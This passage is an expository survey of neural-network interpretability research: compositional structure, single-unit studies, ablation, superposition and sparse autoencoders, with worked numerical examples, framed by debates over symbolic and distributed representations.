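These edits are the best evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such constituents have no effects. But the edits do not have the right effect every time, as replacing a symbol in a working program does, so they do not show that the model handles constituents exactly as a symbolic program would. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic and approach true symbol systems only in some ideal limit.

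Fodor and Pylyshyn might still suspect that a network has a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing of a word and a role. To test this, the researchers left some pairings out when fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network's vectors for pairings were unrelated, the formula would place the left-out letters no better than chance, which for three letters means getting them all right one time in six. It did much better than that for almost all of the networks. The exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

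But the networks themselves had seen these pairings in training. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often handle a word badly in a position where they haven't seen it before. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. The researchers suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

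Our small example suggests another possible reason. Mary's contributions as agent and as patient are orthogonal, so what a later unit learns from one does not carry over to the other. A network can therefore have recurring constituents and still fail to transfer what it learns about one of them between roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected shared constituents to explain why people who have one ability also have related ones, but that explanation also requires later processing to treat a constituent the same way in each role.

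### Network success and the case for symbolic minds

Griffiths and colleagues argue that people's ability to combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples no longer shows that the mind is symbolic, because neural networks now do these things too. Psychologists used to argue that people must think with symbols to do them.

Language models can, for example, write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In about 67% of its sentences, the early language model GPT-2 used a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks also get better at combining familiar elements when researchers train them on many small learning problems that require it. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge the logic of an argument less accurately when they have beliefs about its subject.

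In the paper, Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the steps and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). They think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem well, while networks may give a better account of the steps. They also note that the networks in question learned from language, mathematics and computer code, all of which come from symbolic systems.

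The two papers, both co-authored by McCoy, are compatible. Griffiths and colleagues argue that we cannot infer symbols from behaviour alone, and ask for new evidence, including evidence about how networks might implement symbolic systems. The experiments with DISCOVER provide some of that evidence by looking inside the networks. But the papers differ in emphasis. Griffiths and colleagues describe the algorithmic level as subsymbolic, whereas McCoy and colleagues give approximate symbols a central role there. If McCoy and colleagues are right, a network's success is weaker evidence against symbolic theories than it first appears, because the network may succeed partly by having learned something like symbols.

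It is harder to draw conclusions about people. Language models learn from trillions of words. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million for a human learner, and models trained on that little text are less capable. A child might therefore need to start with some symbolic structure that a network can learn from data. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly. They have not yet tested whether the same formula describes a network's vectors in ordinary language use, much of which such a program could not perform perfectly.

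## What single neurons in trained networks respond to

Editing one word in GPT-OSS changes every number in an activation vector, so we learn little from the edit about what any one unit does. Researchers have also studied units one at a time. Most of the classic studies date from 2013 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. The figures they reported are outdated, but the studies began a dispute that continues today about whether it makes sense to look for content in single units.

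### Units and random directions

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that make the unit most active. If they all show dogs, it seems reasonable to call the unit a dog detector. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied the same test to random directions. A direction v assigns a weight to each unit in a layer, and the test finds the images x whose activation vectors φ(x) have the largest dot product φ(x) · v. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, this is the ordinary test of a single unit.

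In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit responded most to 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. A random direction in the space of activations also picked out digits that resembled one another, and the same happened with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that this space, rather than the individual units, contains most of the meaning.

This is weak evidence that only wholes have content, because the researchers judged the images by eye, and people can find something in common among almost any ten pictures. The images that activate a unit most also don't show how it responds to the rest.

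### Scoring units against labelled images

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They collected images in which people had labelled about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

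IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If the unit's region and the concept's region are the same size, an overlap of 8% is enough, since 8/(100 + 100 − 8) is about 0.042. The threshold is less lenient than it seems, because each unit marks so little of the images that high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers ten times the area that a unit marks, even a unit that marks nothing outside the concept scores only 0.1.

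The researchers also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, an early image network. In its last convolutional layer, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted the method's labels for 71% of those units, compared with 91% for labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because the image collection had too few concepts for simple colours and textures. Some disagreements were about how to describe a response. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

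A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, applied a similar method to VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and runways. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several units sometimes matched the same concept. The network's training images had no labels for the objects in them, yet a simple threshold on one unit's activity distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in new images with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

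To test the claim about random directions, *Network Dissection* randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's 256 units. The rotated version contains the same information, as with the two-unit code for colour and size, and a later layer can undo the rotation. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The image collection lacks labels for many concepts, but this limits the count for the original units as well as the rotated directions, so it does not obviously explain the fall.

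Units probably stand out because many layers use a function called ReLU, which sets each unit's activity to zero if it is negative. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that this makes features more likely to line up with individual units. But a network can work well without this alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales the units' activity during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

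### Removing one unit at a time

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers often rely on ablation, which means fixing a unit's activity, usually at zero, and measuring how the network's performance changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether selective units matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

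(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is its average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds only to one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than other units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, mainly in the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for whole classes, such as cats, not for features, such as fur.

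Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

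In the same layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the effect of any change, because some class will do badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, and this usually harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did.

Small groups of units have larger effects. When Bau and colleagues removed the four units in VGG-16 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. Recognising ski resorts therefore depends on more than one unit, but on far fewer than the whole layer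 contains.

The researchers also changed units in networks that generate pictures, and the units had the effects their labels suggest, but only in a suitable context. Removing 20 "tree" units from a network that draws churches erased more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units could add a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky.

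Ablation can also miss a unit's contribution. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that other units may carry the same information. This happens with the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel. The paper adds that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed selective units to learn. Selective units may matter most early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning at that stage.

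### The localist position

Some researchers argue that single cells in the brain have meanings of their own. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, calls a cell localist if we can interpret its activity without knowing what other cells are doing. Several localist cells may stand for the same concept, and each may contribute to many larger wholes. Roy's example is a model of reading in which each letter unit helps represent many words but still stands for one letter.

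Roy's evidence includes cells in the eye and visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, place cells in the hippocampus, and cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One cell in the medial temporal lobe responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, his written name and the sound of his name, but to nothing else in the test. Roy cites an estimate that 40% of the cells in this region respond to something this explicit.

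Roy gives most attention to an experiment in which people with epilepsy controlled a picture by thinking. Researchers found four neurons in each patient, each responding to a different image. They overlaid two of the images and asked the patient to concentrate on one. A computer made an image clearer when its neuron fired more than the other image's neuron. Patients brought up the right image in 596 of 864 trials (69%). Roy concludes that each neuron's firing had a meaning by itself.

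But the computer compared the neurons with each other, so the experiment does not show that anyone could interpret one of them alone. The researchers had also chosen the neurons by their responses to a limited set of images, so a neuron that seems to mean "Jennifer Aniston" in such a test may respond to many things that nobody showed the patient. Roy himself mentions one cell that responded to both a spider and a snake, and another to both the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

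Roy's definition of a localist unit is also broad. In the coarse code for a dot's position, activity in unit C means "3, 4 or 5" whatever the other units do. The definition therefore counts the unit as localist, although Hinton and colleagues call the code distributed. Roy has a good case that many cells have some content of their own. This is enough to refute the claim that single cells never mean anything, but it does not show that one cell can specify a person or an object.

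### Directions that are clearer than units

Units are easier to interpret than random directions, but other directions may be easier still. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, grouped a network's activation vectors by similarity and used each group to define a direction. They then scored every unit and direction by how similar its five most activating images were, as measured by a separate image network.

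In an early layer of the network ResNet50, 256 of these directions generally scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. When they added pairs of neurons together, most pairs were harder to interpret than the clearer of the two neurons, but some were easier to interpret than either.

The score is only a rough guide. It agreed fairly well with human judgements in early layers, but not in later ones, where we would expect more complex concepts. The method may also favour its own directions, because images that produce similar activation vectors are likely to look alike. The directions scored higher than the neurons even in untrained networks, so learning does not explain all of the difference.

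### One neuron for cats and cars

Some single neurons have a clear meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in an image network called InceptionV1 detect curves. For example, when they adjusted an image to make one of these neurons as active as possible, a curve appeared. When they rotated a picture of a curve, the neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. These results are much stronger evidence than finding that the pictures that activate a neuron look similar.

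The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a subtle feature, but the adjusted images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to each separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already found hidden units that seemed to combine different kinds of image, including one whose adjusted image mixed a yellow dog with a bathtub.

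This polysemantic neuron, like the imagined neuron for clowns and legal Latin, is uninterpretable because it has too many meanings, not because it has none. Such neurons make a network hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections between meanings, all sharing one weight.

Language models seem to have few neurons with simple meanings. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in its neuron's activity. The other neurons may not all be polysemantic, since some may have a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to find or could not describe briefly.

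### More features than units

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies this in a network small enough to understand completely. The network receives a list of feature strengths, x, compresses it into a smaller number of hidden units, and tries to reproduce the list. Its output is

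ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden units. Multiplying by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of this sum with every feature's direction, to estimate how strongly each feature is present. The network then adds a bias to each estimate, and ReLU sets negative results to zero.

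The researchers trained networks with five features and two hidden units. Each feature was zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Some features counted for more than others when the researchers measured the network's errors. The result depended on S:

- When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three.
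- At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Representing an extra feature reduces the network's errors when that feature occurs, but causes interference when the feature's direction is not perpendicular to the others. Without ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit once each hidden unit has a feature. With ReLU, two features in opposite directions do not interfere if only one is present, because the estimate for the absent feature is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. If both are present and equally strong, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

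Sparsity makes these collisions rare. If each of five features is present 20% of the time, two or more occur together in about 26% of inputs, compared with about 8% if each is present 10% of the time. The best arrangement changes abruptly. In an even smaller model with two features and one hidden unit, it jumps from ignoring the less important feature to storing both in opposite directions.

### Five features in a pentagon

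Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72°, or about 0.31, and that of two non-neighbouring directions is cos 144°, or about −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the network therefore also gets an estimate of 0.31 for features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.31 removes this error. The table shows the estimates before and after the network applies the bias and ReLU.

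| Feature | Direction (unit 1, unit 2) | Only 1 present: before | After | 1 and 3 present: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the estimate for feature 1, from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by making the directions longer. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, feature 1 is estimated as 1 and the others as 0. But the correction is exact only when feature 1 is at full strength. If its strength is 0.5, the estimate is about 0.28.

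If features 1 and 3 are both present, the network outputs only feature 2, which is absent. The directions for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for feature 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 were present alone at a strength of 0.62, and no other way of reading the hidden units could distinguish the two cases. The same problem affects every pair of features with a third between them, which is half of the ten possible pairs. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the network recovers two neighbouring features perfectly if both are at full strength.

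Neither hidden unit stands for one feature. Unit 1 has the same activity, 0.31, for features 2 and 5, so only unit 2's activity distinguishes them. However, these hidden units have no ReLU of their own, so we could rotate the whole pentagon without changing the network's output. The mixture each unit carries is therefore arbitrary. In layers that apply ReLU to each unit, there is an advantage to giving a feature its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can both form.

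A large network could store many more features than it has units, with much less interference than in the pentagon. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. For example, two random vectors of 10,000 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular.

### Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons

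Some of the best evidence from a real network is a single case in the image network InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing was not a failure to distinguish them. They interpret it as a way to save neurons, and think it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

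Recent work often assumes that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this explanation widely accepted and adopts it as an assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while a network may need cleaner directions for frequent ones. Neither point shows how many of the polysemantic neurons in a large language model are due to superposition.

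There are other ways for a neuron to become polysemantic. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2024 finding that it can happen by accident, through noise or through a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even without a shortage of units. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the fact that

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

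Some units then respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would see a single unit respond to both and might call it polysemantic, although the network stores only two quantities. The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity, and gives no confirmed example of another cause in a real model.

A reader commenting on the post suggests that some of these neurons may have a single meaning that the researcher does not know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might find a direction that responds both to heat and to two gases mixing, and conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. But it might track entropy, which increases in both cases. This explanation is plausible for some neurons in a language model, but less so for the neuron that responds to whiskers and car fronts.

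If a shortage of units causes polysemanticity, adding units should produce more neurons with a single meaning. *Network Dissection* includes an early experiment that added units. When the researchers tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and removed the fully connected layers after it, many more concepts had a detector. Further increases to 1,024 and then 2,048 units added few new concepts. The first result fits the explanation, although removing the fully connected layers may also have contributed. The levelling off could mean that more concepts of the kind the researchers had labelled would not have helped the network, or that something other than a shortage of units kept the remaining concepts mixed.

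## Splitting network activity into learned features

If a network stores more features than it has units, researchers cannot separate the features by listing what each unit responds to. They have to find each feature's direction, usually without knowing what the features are or how many exist. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each of another network's activation vectors as a sum of a few learned directions.

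### One vector through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. The decoder then uses this sparse code to build a copy of the vector, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each number in f is the activity of one autoencoder unit, called a latent. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by that latent's activity. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

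Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total activity of the latents multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller, without changing the copy.

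Suppose the activation vector is (1.3, 1.4) and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder's weights are the same as the latents' directions, each latent has a bias of −0.4, and the decoder's bias is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Weighted sum | After bias and ReLU | Contribution to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.3 | 0 | (0, 0) |

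The copy is (0.9, 1.2), so the reconstruction error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.75 and the loss is 0.95. Without the biases, latents 1 and 2 would have activities of 1.9 and 0.2 and the copy would be perfect, but the penalty would bring the loss to 1.05. Training would therefore favor the less accurate copy with one active latent. If λ were 0.1, the perfect copy would have the lower loss, 0.21 compared with 0.35. The number of parts an autoencoder finds in a vector therefore depends partly on the λ the researcher chooses.

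Latent 1 contributes to both numbers in the copy, so it does not correspond to either original unit. The autoencoder does not label it, so researchers interpret it by looking at which inputs activate it and what happens when they change its activity.

### Anthropic's results in 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely.

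One latent responded to Arabic script. In the training text, 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

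For a more general comparison, a person rated how well they could interpret a sample of latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented, while the median latent scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident and specific explanation. Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote explanations, and the researchers tested whether a model could use them to predict which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. The model's predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

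The latents also captured much of what the layer did. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement to its predictions. In one run with the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the copies accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activation vectors. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active and about 12 million were.

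For each of four latents with apparently simple meanings, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted the proposed meaning, on a scale from 0 to 3. The fit was good for examples that activated the latent strongly and poorer for those that activated it weakly. One of the four responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Russian and Japanese text and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers raised this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model under study began to describe itself as the bridge.

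*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a latent that responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It responded to other programming errors too, such as dividing by zero. Raising its activity made the model output an error message for correct code. Lowering it made the model predict the output faulty code would have produced without the error.

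These experiments are good evidence that some meaningful parts of a network's activity are directions spread over many neurons, but they do not show that the network is made of such parts. Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether models are composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

### Einstein and the blue square

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units cannot be split into smaller ones). This is stricter than the canonical decomposition that philosophers discuss for pictures, which requires only that there be one privileged way to divide a picture. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would give a canonical set.

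Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving latents from larger ones into smaller ones. They used eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for a newer model, Gemma 2. If adding a latent improved the smaller autoencoder's copies, that latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

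Other latents in the larger dictionaries carried much the same information as latents in the smaller ones. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Others seemed to combine several latents, and the sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose a network represents blue and square with two perpendicular directions, and a blue square activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder with separate latents for colours and shapes needs a total activity of 2 to copy the vector. An autoencoder with a "blue square" latent, whose direction lies halfway between the two, needs only √2, or about 1.41. Both copy the vector exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. If the dictionary has room for every combination, training therefore favours combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

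To see whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary. It rewrote each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, became a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They then gave a language model descriptions of these parts and asked it to pick the original from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

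This is convincing evidence that many latents are not atomic in the geometric sense, but weaker evidence about how the network represents Einstein. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The directions could also overlap because the network makes similar predictions about Einstein and other scientists, rather than because it represents Einstein as a combination of parts.

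### The same data with different starting weights

Uniqueness is easier to test because researchers can train an autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activation vectors in the same order, varying only the random initial weights.

The latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They measured similarity by the dot product of two vectors of length 1, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°,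 which is close in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Autoencoders trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents per autoencoder, the figure was 42%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia only slowly increased the share of latents that had a counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

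Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the second autoencoder responded to something unrelated. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the autoencoders had better explanations.

The amount of overlap depends on the method, so the 30% figure does not apply generally. Overlap rose with longer training, and it was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty described above than for a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the older type and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger dictionaries were approaching one true list.

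Different dictionaries can still produce equally good copies, as in the example of the blue square. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many separate low points where training can settle. If a network stores some features along curves, different autoencoders may also approximate the same curve with different straight directions.

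Some latents recur even between networks. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from different starting weights and found a latent for Arabic script whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the corresponding latent in the first model. A latent that recurs is a better candidate for one of the network's own units than one that appears in a single run. Recurrence does not prove that it is one, because both networks learned from the same text and may share a latent only because the text contains an obvious pattern.

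### Interpretable latents in a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how far patterns in the text can explain the results. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained model's vectors for input tokens, while others randomised these too.

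For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the latent. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word was repeated.

Scores for the control were close to chance. The trained and random models often had similar scores, especially the larger models. For example, in one model before any training, one latent responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers".

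Even in a network with random weights, the word "papers" always enters as the same vector, and the weights turn it into another vector that usually differs from those for other words. An autoencoder can learn to pick out that second vector, producing a latent that is easy to explain. But the latent's meaning comes from the input, and the network has learned nothing about papers.

In the later layers of the trained models, latents tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had good explanations. Most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model as a control. They found many latents for single words and could not make much sense of the rest.

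Heap and colleagues conclude only that average explanation scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result also does little to weaken the evidence from steering experiments, because the autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, not on what later layers do with them. If raising the latent for code errors makes a model write an error message, the match between the latent's causes and its effects is therefore a property of the model. A random network produces nonsense whichever latents are active.

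### Detecting properties with latents

If latents were the network's own units of meaning, we might expect them to help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested latents on probing, which means training a small classifier, or probe, to detect a property from a network's activation vectors. They collected 113 datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences, and mainly used the language model Gemma 2 9B.

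They compared probes that used 16 or 128 selected latents with five standard methods that used the original activation vectors. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on some of the data and tested it on the rest. When they included the latent-based probes among the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The researchers then made the tasks harder by providing few examples, making one answer much more common than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing on a different kind of text. The latents gave no consistent advantage in any condition. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64. "Living rooms" would therefore have been the wrong label for this latent, or at least too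 general a one.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for latents when the probe used every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. Latents beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks when probes used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the latents could use every token. But once the standard methods could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

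In one case, a latent conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. A standard probe led to the same discovery, although the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

These results are a good reason not to prefer latents for routine probing, but they are weaker evidence on whether latents are real parts of the network. A standard probe can already use any weighted sum of the original numbers, so it can find a direction without a dictionary. The autoencoder's copy is also imperfect and has lost some information. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of the network's features might help only a little.

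Probing also starts from a property that the researcher has already thought of. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title recommends using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". This is reasonable, because nobody would have trained a probe for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. But a sparse autoencoder can suggest useful ideas without dividing the network's activity correctly.

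### Cutting a vector and cutting a photograph

Activation vectors are only partly like pictures as Fodor thought of them. He thought pictures have no privileged parts, and the vectors may seem to have none either, since many different dictionaries can divide the same vectors.

One way to divide an activation vector is to keep some of its numbers and discard the rest. In the example above, this would separate 1.3 from 1.4. All three latents can affect the first number and two can affect the second, so neither number belongs to a single latent. Part of a distributed pattern therefore need not represent part of what the whole pattern represents, as part of a photograph does.

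The other way, which autoencoders use, is to divide the vector into vectors that add up to it. There are endlessly many ways to do this. For example,

(1.3, 1.4) = (5, −2) + (−3.7, 3.4).

These two pieces are much longer than the original and largely cancel each other out. The network may never produce anything like either of them, so we have no reason to think they mean anything. A random scrap of a photograph, by contrast, still shows which colours were where.

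The activity along any direction carries some information about the input, which is enough for content by the loosest standard, but that content is usually thin. In AlexNet, far fewer concepts had a detector among randomly rotated directions than among the network's own units, so most arbitrary directions seem less like half a portrait than like a scrap in which nobody can identify anything.

The pieces of a vector also depend on one another in a way that pieces of a photograph do not. With latents 1 and 2 from the table, we can write the vector exactly as 1.9 times direction 1 plus 0.2 times direction 2. If we replace direction 2 with (1, 0), we have to write it as

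(1.3, 1.4) = 1.75 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 × (1, 0).

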